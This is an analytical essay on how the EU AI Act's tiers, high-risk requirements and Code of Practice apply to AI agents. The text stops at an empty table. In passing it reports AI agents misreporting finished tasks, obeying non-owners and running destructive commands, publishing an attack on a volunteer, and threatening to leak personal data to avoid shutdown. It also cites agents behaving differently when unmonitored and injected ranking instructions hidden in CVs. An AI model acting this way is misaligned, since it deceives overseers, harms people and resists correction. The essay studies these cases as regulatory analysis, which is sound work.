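Suppose instead that a company sells an agent specifically for checking tenants' creditworthiness and has assessed it for that use. Some likely results, inferred from the definition, are:

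| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent uses its documented tools in a different order | No, if the first assessment covered this |
| A customer adds a calendar for booking viewings | Probably not, if it doesn't affect the scores |
| A customer adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably, because new data bring new risks of bias |
| The agent remembers which tenants the customer chose, and its scores shift to match | Yes, if this was unplanned and affects accuracy or bias |
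| The provider replaces the model | Depends on whether it planned and assessed the replacement |

When a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider can therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing a wide range of behaviour at the start. But it must also assess that range, so stating that the agent "may use any available tool" shouldn't be enough.

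Memory and changed behaviour are the hardest cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes planned adaptation, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, from learning that updates the model and from unexpected drift. Long-term memory can cause drift even though the model stays the same. An agent may also find a new way to combine its tools without anyone changing the software, and it is debatable whether this is "a change to an AI system". The paper traces the difficulty to product safety law, which was written for separate events such as software updates rather than gradual change.

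Its practical solution is that providers should save dated versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare the agent's behaviour with what they first assessed. Without such records, a provider can't tell whether an odd result is ordinary variation or a lasting shift. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift already can't be placed on the EU market. That conclusion is premature, because the high-risk duties for Annex III uses don't apply until December 2027.

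A change to one system can also affect another. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was calibrated to the old ratings and may now perform worse. If the first provider had planned the update, probably neither system has been substantially modified. Treating the two as one system would help only if somebody were responsible for the whole. The draft's rule on linked systems also appears in its chapter on Annex III, whereas medical devices come under Annex I.

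### Where the legal analyses disagree

In 2025, Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote *Ahead of the Curve*, an early legal analysis of agents, for the think tank The Future Society. Hacker and Holweg cite it to support classifying agents as AI systems, and as general-purpose AI systems if they can do enough different tasks. They also cite it on the possible gap that the law might regulate a model but not its *scaffolding*, the software that lets the model plan, remember and use tools. This gap exists for an agent with no listed use, particularly if it runs on a model too small to carry systemic risk.

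Gardhouse and colleagues, including Oueslati, build on that report. They argue that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries at deployment, stable risks and well-defined company roles, and that agents strain all three assumptions. The letting company's agent supports their argument, because its use, its components and the company's legal role could all change after purchase. But most of their paper concerns agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk. The tenant's agent may meet neither condition, in which case the problem is that few duties apply.

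The analyses differ most clearly on general-purpose agents. Hacker and Holweg, writing a month before the Commission's draft, argue that having a general purpose never makes a system high-risk by itself. They rely on the wording of Article 25(1)(c), but that wording is also compatible with the draft, which does not treat systems with consistent limits as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* is stricter and advises companies that sell general agent platforms to restrict high-risk uses both contractually and technically, or to design for the strictest tier they can foresee. The advice is prudent, but it overstates the role of foreseeable misuse in classification under the law.

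They also start from different parts of the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* tells providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. It sorts common agents into nine groups, from customer service to personal assistants, and lists the laws that each group's actions could trigger. An inventory of the tenant's agent would show that it reads private emails, handles financial data and affects movers who never agreed to use it. The inventory would also be a baseline for detecting later modifications.

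But an inventory alone can't determine the tier. "Reads payslips and estimates affordable rent" describes both the tenant's agent and the letting company's, and only the letting company's agent evaluates an applicant. A provider also can't list every action of an agent with a web browser, since each website offers new ones.

Hacker and Holweg focus on the *orchestration layer*, the part that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other agents and checks their work. Examining this layer is a good way to find risks that don't appear in any single agent, such as when a document collector and an income checker together decide who gets a flat. This focus is less useful for a single agent, and there may be no separate orchestration layer when agents from independent companies just exchange messages.

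Hacker and Holweg's most original argument is about Annex I products, such as medical devices. If a doctor uses a general agent for diagnosis, the agent may not be a medical device, because classification under medical device law depends on the manufacturer's purpose. They argue that Article 25(1)(c) should override this and make the doctor the provider of a high-risk system, because otherwise the provision would have almost no effect on Annex I products. The aim is sensible, but the wording doesn't support their reading. A system must become high-risk "in accordance with Article 6", which for these products means that the relevant product law must cover them and require an outside assessment. Hacker and Holweg themselves would prefer the legislators to amend the Act.

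Finally, they see no urgent need for a separate category of general-purpose agents, partly because cybersecurity and liability law cover many of the remaining risks. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that no EU law requires an agent to be safe for people before it goes on sale if it is outside the high-risk tier and not built into a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may require the tenant's agent to resist attempts to steal her bank details, but it doesn't require the agent to fill in her benefits form correctly.

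## Can an agent meet the high-risk requirements?

An agent that a company sells for one listed use can probably meet most of the high-risk requirements, provided the company limits what the agent can do and keeps checking it. An agent sold for every task probably can't, because its provider would have to test it for every listed use.

Suppose a recruitment software company sells the furniture retailer a hiring agent. The agent reads applications, emails applicants for missing details, ranks them, books interviews and sends rejections. It is clearly high-risk, because its provider sells it for hiring. From December 2027 it must meet four requirements that legislators wrote with simpler systems in mind.

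### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. This assumes that someone who knows a system's purpose can work out what might go wrong. A CV sorter has a fairly short list of risks, such as marking down older applicants or misreading foreign qualifications. The hiring agent could do both, and could also promise someone a salary or send a rejection to the wrong person.

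Anthropic's Project Vend trials show how varied an agent's mistakes can be. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful items, but the shop lost money. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

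A second phase, with newer models and better tools, largely ended the loss-making weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The agent still nearly agreed to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and offered a colleague a security job for less than California's minimum wage.

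The trials were informal. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. Many of the customers were employees trying to trick the agent. The models are also more than a year old, so the losses are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

A provider can foresee that an agent might agree to something unlawful without predicting the specific case. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used, which is true, but one safeguard, such as giving the agent no authority to make contracts, would have covered both the onions and the security job. Article 9 also requires regular review, which suits agents well because users keep finding new ways to mislead them.

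A greater weakness is that the provider decides so much for itself. *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), the European standards bodies' draft standard for Article 9, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The hiring agent's provider could therefore choose how many wrongful rejections to tolerate, and an authority would have few comparable products to judge that choice against.

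### Logging

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists the purposes of these records as detecting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and helping deployers monitor it in use. The rule depends on someone being able to reconstruct from the records how the system was working.

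An agent's actions are easy to record, because every email and calendar entry passes through ordinary software that can log it. Tracing a decision to its cause is harder when the agent takes many steps. The hiring agent might reject someone because it misread the date on a forklift licence forty steps earlier, so a useful log has to connect the rejection to that step.

The draft defines an event broadly, including an expected change that doesn't happen, though examples such as temperature readings and a device switching off are of little help to a company building a hiring agent. The broad definition matters because agents can misreport their own work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make agents misbehave. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. If the hiring agent reports that it has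 invited an applicant, the log should therefore show whether the email left the server.

Logs are less reliable as evidence of why an agent did something. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written explanation may not match the reasoning behind its behaviour. An investigator would learn more by changing the licence date and running the application again, but can do this only if the provider has kept the same version of the agent.

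The draft also requires providers to ensure that, where harm is irreversible, logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. In hiring, that could take much longer than the six months for which deployers must keep logs, because a rejected applicant may not learn for a year that an agent misread her licence.

### Human oversight and the stop button

*Article 14*, as currently published on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

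Human oversight works best when there is a pause between an output and its consequences. A CV sorter's ranking stays on the screen until a manager acts on it, but the hiring agent could send 35 rejections in a few seconds, and a stop button wouldn't recall them. If the manager pressed it halfway through, the system might not be in a safe state, because some applicants might have been invited to interviews that were not in anyone's calendar.

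Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) describe a more dramatic case in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. In February 2026, an agent wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Someone could delete the article, but people would already have read it.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14 naively assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. The criticism is fair for the stop-button provision but too harsh on the article as a whole. The article requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and overseers need the specific abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". It therefore doesn't require every action to be reversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* sensibly concludes that a person should approve an irreversible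 action beforehand if reviewing it afterwards would leave an unacceptable risk.

The hiring agent could draft its rejections and wait for a manager to approve them. Meanwhile it could carry on with steps that don't depend on her answer, such as booking interviews for the five best applicants.

Where the provider puts these approval points makes a big difference. If 40 applications take five steps each and the manager spends 30 seconds approving each step, she would need an hour and 40 minutes, and she would probably soon stop reading. Approving only the 35 rejections would take less than 20 minutes and focus her attention on the decisions that can deny someone a job.

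Approval is useful only if the approver sometimes refuses. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put another AI agent in charge of its AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervising agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suggests that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. An AI supervisor is therefore a weak substitute for the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

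Human managers can also approve an agent's decisions too readily. Article 14 requires only that the system enable people to remain aware of this automation bias. The draft oversight standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body DIN, has a section on testing for it. A provider could, for example, insert some plainly wrong rejections into a trial and count how many the managers catch. Other sections cover reaction times, overloaded supervisors, and situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, all of which are relevant to agents.

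Some agents can start and finish work without human involvement, including six in the 2025 AI Agent Index. A company could hardly sell such an agent for hiring without adding a way for a person to intervene before it rejects applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that deployers must put complex oversight measures into practice, even if the provider specifies them. But the retailer must follow the provider's instructions, so a clear instruction to approve each rejection should bind it. Building the approval step into the software would be safer still, because a busy manager couldn't skip it. This makes the agent slower and less autonomous, but that loss to the customer is small compared with the harm of an unfair rejection.

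### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. In the instructions, the provider must state the accuracy levels and how it measured them. The accuracy requirement assumes that someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one.

That is possible for parts of the hiring agent's work. The provider can take 500 old applications, have people record who holds a forklift licence, and count the agent's mistakes. But there is no single correct ranking of forty applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about an agent that allocates housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities can favour different people. An ordinary CV sorter has the same problem, and many of the other uses in Annex III also involve judgement.

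Agents add the problem of long chains. Suppose each of the 200 steps in the hiring round has the same chance of being right, and mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of a round without any mistakes is then:

| Accuracy of each step | Calculation | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99²⁰⁰ | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.999²⁰⁰ | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.9999²⁰⁰ | 98% |

These figures are only illustrative, because mistakes tend to cluster and an agent can correct some of its own. But they show why a claim of "99% accuracy" in the instruction manual could badly mislead the retailer. The manual would be more useful if it stated how often the agent gets a fact about an applicant wrong, contacts the wrong person, or ranks the same application very differently when run again.

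Robustness is easier to apply, as Gardhouse and colleagues accept, because it means that behaviour stays stable when conditions change. Project Vend's second-phase system did much better in Anthropic's offices, but when Wall Street Journal reporters tried it, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. A provider that tested its agent only on cooperative users would have missed these failures. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, agents with email and command-line access obeyed people who weren't their owners and carried out destructive commands. The hiring agent's provider should therefore test it with applicants who try to manipulate it, for instance by hiding "rank this person first" in a CV.

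Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act's approach to robustness is narrow, focusing on technical faults, backups and fail-safes. They give the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins, which no backup system would have prevented. However, Article 15 mentions backups only as an option for providers, and it expressly covers errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. An authority could reasonably require tests of such interactions.

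### Narrower permissions

The simplest way to make all four requirements easier to meet is to give the agent less power. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. The provider should instead withhold the tool that deletes files. An agent that only summarises emails needs permission to read them, but not to send or delete them. Anthropic did something like this in Project Vend by giving the shopkeeper no means of payment, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

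For the hiring agent, fewer permissions would mean fewer risks to assess, shorter logs and fewer actions to approve. But limiting permissions can't prevent harm from actions the agent needs for its job. An agent that can draft rejections can still draft one for the best applicant, so narrower permissions have to be combined with approval points and tests.

### Agents that drift

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents can't comply if their behavior drifts in ways the provider can't trace. If a provider can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the original assessment, it can't show that the agent remains accurate or that people can oversee it properly. This problem should be resolved by the time the high-risk duties apply.

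The conclusion is right, but it follows almost directly from the word "untraceable". The draft logging standard defines traceability as being able to verify from the logs that a system still matches the version placed on the market and stays within its intended purpose, so an agent with untraceable drift fails by definition. The important questions are how many agents have this problem and whether their providers can fix it.

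The paper gives some reason for optimism. It cites a study by Rath that identified three kinds of drift in multi-agent systems and found that the decline was measurable, although it wasn't steady and current monitoring tools aren't designed to detect it. The paper recommends comparing the agent with its original assessment and setting thresholds that trigger a new one.

The hiring agent's provider could do this fairly cheaply. Before sale, it could run the same 500 applications twenty times to learn how much the rankings normally vary. It could then repeat the test every week and investigate any change larger than the normal variation. It could also clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, so that one manager's preferences don't influence the next round.

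This would be much harder for an agent that runs a whole office, because no fixed set of tests represents its work. The paper argues that providers of multi-agent systems currently can't demonstrate compliance because there are no validated methods for evaluating drift in those systems. This argument is stronger than the one about untraceable drift. Still, the Act requires "appropriate" performance rather than a particular scientific method, and a provider that limits its agents to a few repeatable tasks has a reasonable chance of persuading an authority that they comply.

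### What the European standards add

Standards could settle many of these questions, but most are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The process can be slow. For example, the draft quality management standard failed a vote that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standards bodies published the final version in October.

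The other dates come from the ETUC newsletter, the logging draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*:

| Standard | Article | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | Draft out for comment in May 2026; publication listed for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | 14 | German consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |
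| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft due to go to the Commission in February 2026, before public comment |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft out for comment in May 2026; publication listed for 12 January 2027 |

If the logging standard appears on the listed date, providers will have about six months before the duties for Annex III uses begin. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that following a published standard brings a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers can comply without a standard, but they have to justify their own methods, which is harder for a small company selling a new kind of product.

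The draft standards contain little directly about agents, and neither the logging draft nor the risk management draft mentions them in its scope. The Future Society predicted in 2025 that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives a more hopeful assessment, partly because the risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and how it adapts in use.

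Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, the use of personal data across contexts, and accuracy in open-ended tasks. Explicit guidance is most needed on accuracy. A company can adapt general rules on logging and oversight to a hiring agent fairly easily, but to test the accuracy of a 200-step chain, it needs to know whether to count wrong steps, failed tasks or harmed applicants.

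### Is the problem the tier, the requirements or the agents?

The tier itself seems right for the hiring agent. An applicant needs at least as much protection from software that rejects her as from software that only advises a manager to do so. Lighter rules for agents would also reward companies for removing people from the process.

The high-risk requirements are mostly workable for agents, because terms such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" let providers account for an agent's particular risks. The main exception is accuracy. The Act requires providers to declare a level of accuracy but doesn't explain what accuracy means for a long task with several acceptable results.

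The requirements are difficult to meet mostly because today's agents are so broad and the methods for testing them are still immature. Under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, the provider of an agent sold for all uses without exclusions would need evidence that the agent can rank applicants, assess borrowers and mark exams, among many other uses. Few providers could produce that evidence, so most would probably exclude the listed uses. Unless they also blocked those uses, the retailer could still have the general agent reject 35 people without the tests, logs or approval step that the hiring agent's provider had to build.

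## Do the tiers cover loss of control and catastrophic risk?

The tiers hardly cover loss of control and catastrophic risk, which the Act deals with mainly in its chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter's risk duties apply only to providers of the most capable models, and the accompanying Code of Practice lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A weapon, a shutdown and a power cut

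Suppose the company behind the furniture retailer's assistant has excluded every Annex III use. Someone asks the assistant how to make a biological weapon and gets substantial help. No Article 5 ban applies. Annex III has no entry for weapons, and adding one would achieve little, because no provider intends its chatbot to be used to make them. Article 50 requires only that the user can tell they are talking to a machine.

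By contrast, the newest ban requires the provider of an image generator to have reasonable safeguards against producing child sexual abuse material, whatever the generator is for. The tiers contain no similar rule for weapons. If the assistant were high-risk for some other reason, as it could be if its provider has not excluded CV screening, Article 9 would require the provider to reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety, arguably including the risk from biological weapons.

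An agent that resists being switched off is also mostly outside the tiers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information it had found there unless they cancelled the plan. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but it doesn't measure how common it is in real offices.

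If the retailer's office agent threatened a manager in this way, the closest provision would be the ban on manipulation. It probably wouldn't apply, because it covers techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, whereas a threat works because the victim understands it. Article 14 requires a way to halt a system safely, but only for high-risk systems. If an agent just answers email and orders stock, nothing in the tiers requires its provider to ensure that anyone can switch it off.

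The power cut seems to fit the tiers better, because Annex III lists critical infrastructure. Suppose an electricity grid operator buys an agent for office work and carelessly gives it access to the maintenance schedule. When an employee asks it to clear a backlog, the agent takes two power lines out of service on the same evening, and part of a city loses power.

The entry covers only AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply. Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A system that could damage the grid therefore falls outside the entry unless it is intended as a safety component. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure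 Spotlight* calls the entry a "narrow gateway".

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the high-risk category is. It includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not one that warns the control room of a likely outage. It also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the electricity supply. The draft even excludes a tool that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, though this tool is hard to tell apart from the high-risk example.

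The Omnibus, which became law after the Commission published the draft, may widen the entry through its rule on components whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the Commission should reconsider its forecasting example. But the rule probably doesn't cover the office agent, because Annex III still requires the provider to intend the system for running the supply. The operator might have become the provider if it had deliberately put the agent in charge of the power lines, but it granted the permission carelessly, which is hardly a decision to give the agent a new purpose.

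### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact must come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale among the companies and people that use the model.

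Help with making a biological weapon fits this definition well, because a much weaker model would probably give little help beyond what a textbook gives. Resistance to shutdown fits if it comes from the model itself, because every product built on the model could then resist shutdown too.

Whether the power cut counts as a systemic risk depends on its cause. If hackers used an advanced model to find and exploit a flaw in the grid's control software, the risk would be systemic. If the agent failed to notice that both lines served the same district, the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced models, because a weaker model could have made the same mistake. Such a mistake may be the most likely cause, and it could fall outside both the tiers and the model chapter.

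The European Commission's *Recital 110* supports a broader reading. It lists reliability, autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also mentions models that can control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

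A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. This recital also doesn't mention human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", though its list of risks is open-ended and could include worse events.

### The Code's four mandatory risks

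The Act doesn't explain how providers should assess and reduce systemic risk, but the Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The text of its safety and security chapter, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to consider four risks in every case:

| Risk | What it means | Related scenario |
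|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes such weapons much easier to build or use, makes them more harmful, or contributes to an accident | The biological weapon |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The agent that resists shutdown |
| Cyber offence | The model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier or more damaging | The power cut, if hackers caused it |
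| Harmful manipulation | The model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None of the three |

The chapter's warning signs for these and other risks include a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research. Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, drawing on examples such as harm to public mental health and the concentration of power.

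### From identifying a risk to reporting it

A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge risk. The framework must also estimate when the company expects its models to reach the next level of danger. Before releasing a model, the company then goes through these steps:

1. **Identify.** It lists the model's systemic risks, including the mandatory four, and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
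2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The tests must bring out the model's full abilities, including with the tools it is likely to have in use, and must minimise the chance that the model hides them.
3. **Decide.** It compares the results with limits it set in its framework, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
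4. **Mitigate.** If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse, restricting access or protecting the model against theft. Then it starts again from step 1.
5. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

An invented example shows how this could work for biological weapons. The AI company asks 100 people without laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Of the 50 who use only a search engine, 5 succeed. Of the 50 who also use the model, 20 succeed. Under the company's framework, more than doubling the success rate is unacceptable, so the company can't release the model yet.

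The company adds filters and repeats the test with new participants, and 7 succeed. That is below the limit of 10, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance, which is one reason for the safety margin. The company must also try to defeat its own filters. If 18 people succeed once they know a common trick for getting past the filters, the company needs better safeguards.

The Code's weak point is that it sets no maximum level of risk. It requires the company to define measurable levels itself and justify them, so another company could tolerate a fivefold increase and still follow every step, unless the AI Office rejected its reasoning.

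Independent outsiders must normally test the model as well. A company can skip this if it searches properly and finds no one qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one it already considers safe. Models released before July 2025 can serve as that comparison without having gone through the five steps. This exemption is narrow, because the new model must score no higher than the older one on the relevant tests, apart from trivial differences, and a leading model in 2026 would easily outscore one from early 2025.

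After release, the company keeps monitoring the model, and for its most capable models it normally updates the report at least every six months. It must also report serious incidents quickly once it learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
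| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The word "irreversible" narrows the two-day deadline. If engineers restored the city's electricity by morning, the model's provider could argue that the deadline didn't apply.

### Who has signed, and do they comply?

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

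Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). His objection would be weak if it were about the Code's choice of risks, because recital 110 of the Act already mentions weapons, hacking and problems of control. It is more plausible as an objection to the detailed procedures, many of which have no direct equivalent in the Act.

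Providers that refuse to sign the code of practice are still bound by the Act and must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission. If one of Meta's models carries systemic risk, Meta must still assess and reduce that risk. It can propose its own method, but it has to persuade the AI Office that the method is adequate. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

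There appears to be no published assessment of how well signatories follow the safety and security chapter. What exists is indirect:

- In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work matches the Code, according to Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. This is a company's account of itself.
- The same month, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported an outside review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The review is a reason for concern, but it did not measure compliance with the Code.
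- In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

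Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because the full reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Even the Commission is still working out what some commitments require. In October, more than a year after most providers signed the code, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report covers who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk and includes a checklist for providers.

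### Is the model chapter enough?

Defenders of the Act's design can argue that the tiers were never meant for catastrophic risk. The European Parliament's research service distinguishes systems from models, so the absence of weapons from Annex III needn't be a gap. The Commission evidently thinks the model chapter covers loss of control. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission included loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address.

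This argument works well for biological weapons. The danger comes from the information the model can provide, and its developer can test for that once and cover every product that uses the model. A recruitment company that builds a hiring tool on the model shouldn't have to bring in virologists to test for it again.

It works less well for agents. Carey argues that the split between models and systems leaves a gap, because a system through which a systemic risk occurs may escape meaningful oversight unless it is in a high-risk category. The Code narrows this gap by requiring model providers to consider foreseeable tools and software around the model. But the developer of the model behind the grid operator's agent can test the model only with typical office tools. The developer can't know that one operator has connected the agent to a maintenance schedule, and the company that sells the agent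 has no matching duty to check.

Other critics think the model chapter is too weak even for models. Carey objects that the Act lets private companies determine much of what systemic risk means. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, and that companies decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing.

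The weakest part of this criticism is the complaint that the rules are voluntary, because the duties behind the voluntary Code are mandatory. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, besides imposing fines, the Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market.

The objection about companies' own judgement is stronger. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defends the Code and points out that companies must decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable. That makes it harder to excuse a bad test result. But a company can revise its framework if it records what it changed and why, and competition gives it a reason to raise the limits.

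Signatories must justify in detail why they consider a model's risks acceptable and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office, so Martino Lena goes too far in claiming that nobody compels providers to disclose these choices as decisions. But there is no common limit on acceptable risk. One company may accept a risk that another would reject, and the public usually can't compare their standards.

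The AI Office therefore needs expert staff who can challenge a company's reasoning. In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who led its drafting recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, so the growing number of models above the compute threshold could leave too little staff time for each.

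The drafters also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. The Commission has since set up a confidential one, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It could matter a lot, because an employee may know that managers raised a risk limit to meet a launch date, a reason the official report might omit.

Another objection is that catastrophic risk is too speculative for a law based on product safety. Carey's work best supports this objection, although he favours regulating these models. He contrasts AI's "speculative, diffuse" systemic risks with well-documented financial crises, and notes that threats to democracy and fundamental rights are harder to quantify than physical dangers. A lift manufacturer can measure how often a brake fails, but nobody has a comparable failure rate for humans losing control of an AI model, and the Code allows a rating as vague as "moderate".

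The strength of this argument depends on the risk. Researchers can measure, before any attack, whether a model helps novices with a harmless substitute for weapons work or can break into a copy of a company's network. Loss of control is harder to measure. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring but behave differently otherwise, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in use.

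That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't justify dropping the duties, because several of them are useful whatever the probability is. Securing a model against theft also protects a company's most valuable property, and checking that people can still shut an agent down is sensible even if the agent never does anything worse than order the wrong product.

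## Does the Act reach AI agents before release and inside the laboratory?

The Act covers some AI agents before release and inside the laboratory. It applies to tests on a model that the developer already sells in the EU, and probably to the development of a model that later goes on sale there. The hardest case is a model that never leaves the company. The company may have no duties under the Act for such a model, however dangerous it is.

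Suppose the company behind the furniture retailer's assistant finishes training its next model in March and releases it in September. Between those months, it tests whether the model can break into computer networks, with some safeguards turned off to measure its full ability. Its engineers also use the model as an agent to write code. The company could easily lose control of the model during this period, because nobody yet knows what it can do, so rules that applied only from release would come too late. Neither activity is an Annex III use, so whether the Act covers them depends almost entirely on its chapter on general-purpose models.

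### What the Act leaves out

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's text. An AI system can also come under the Act when a company puts it into service for its own use in the EU. An agent that runs only on its developer's computers in California meets neither definition.

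Four passages deal with research and internal use:

| Text | What it leaves out | Limit |
|---|---|---|
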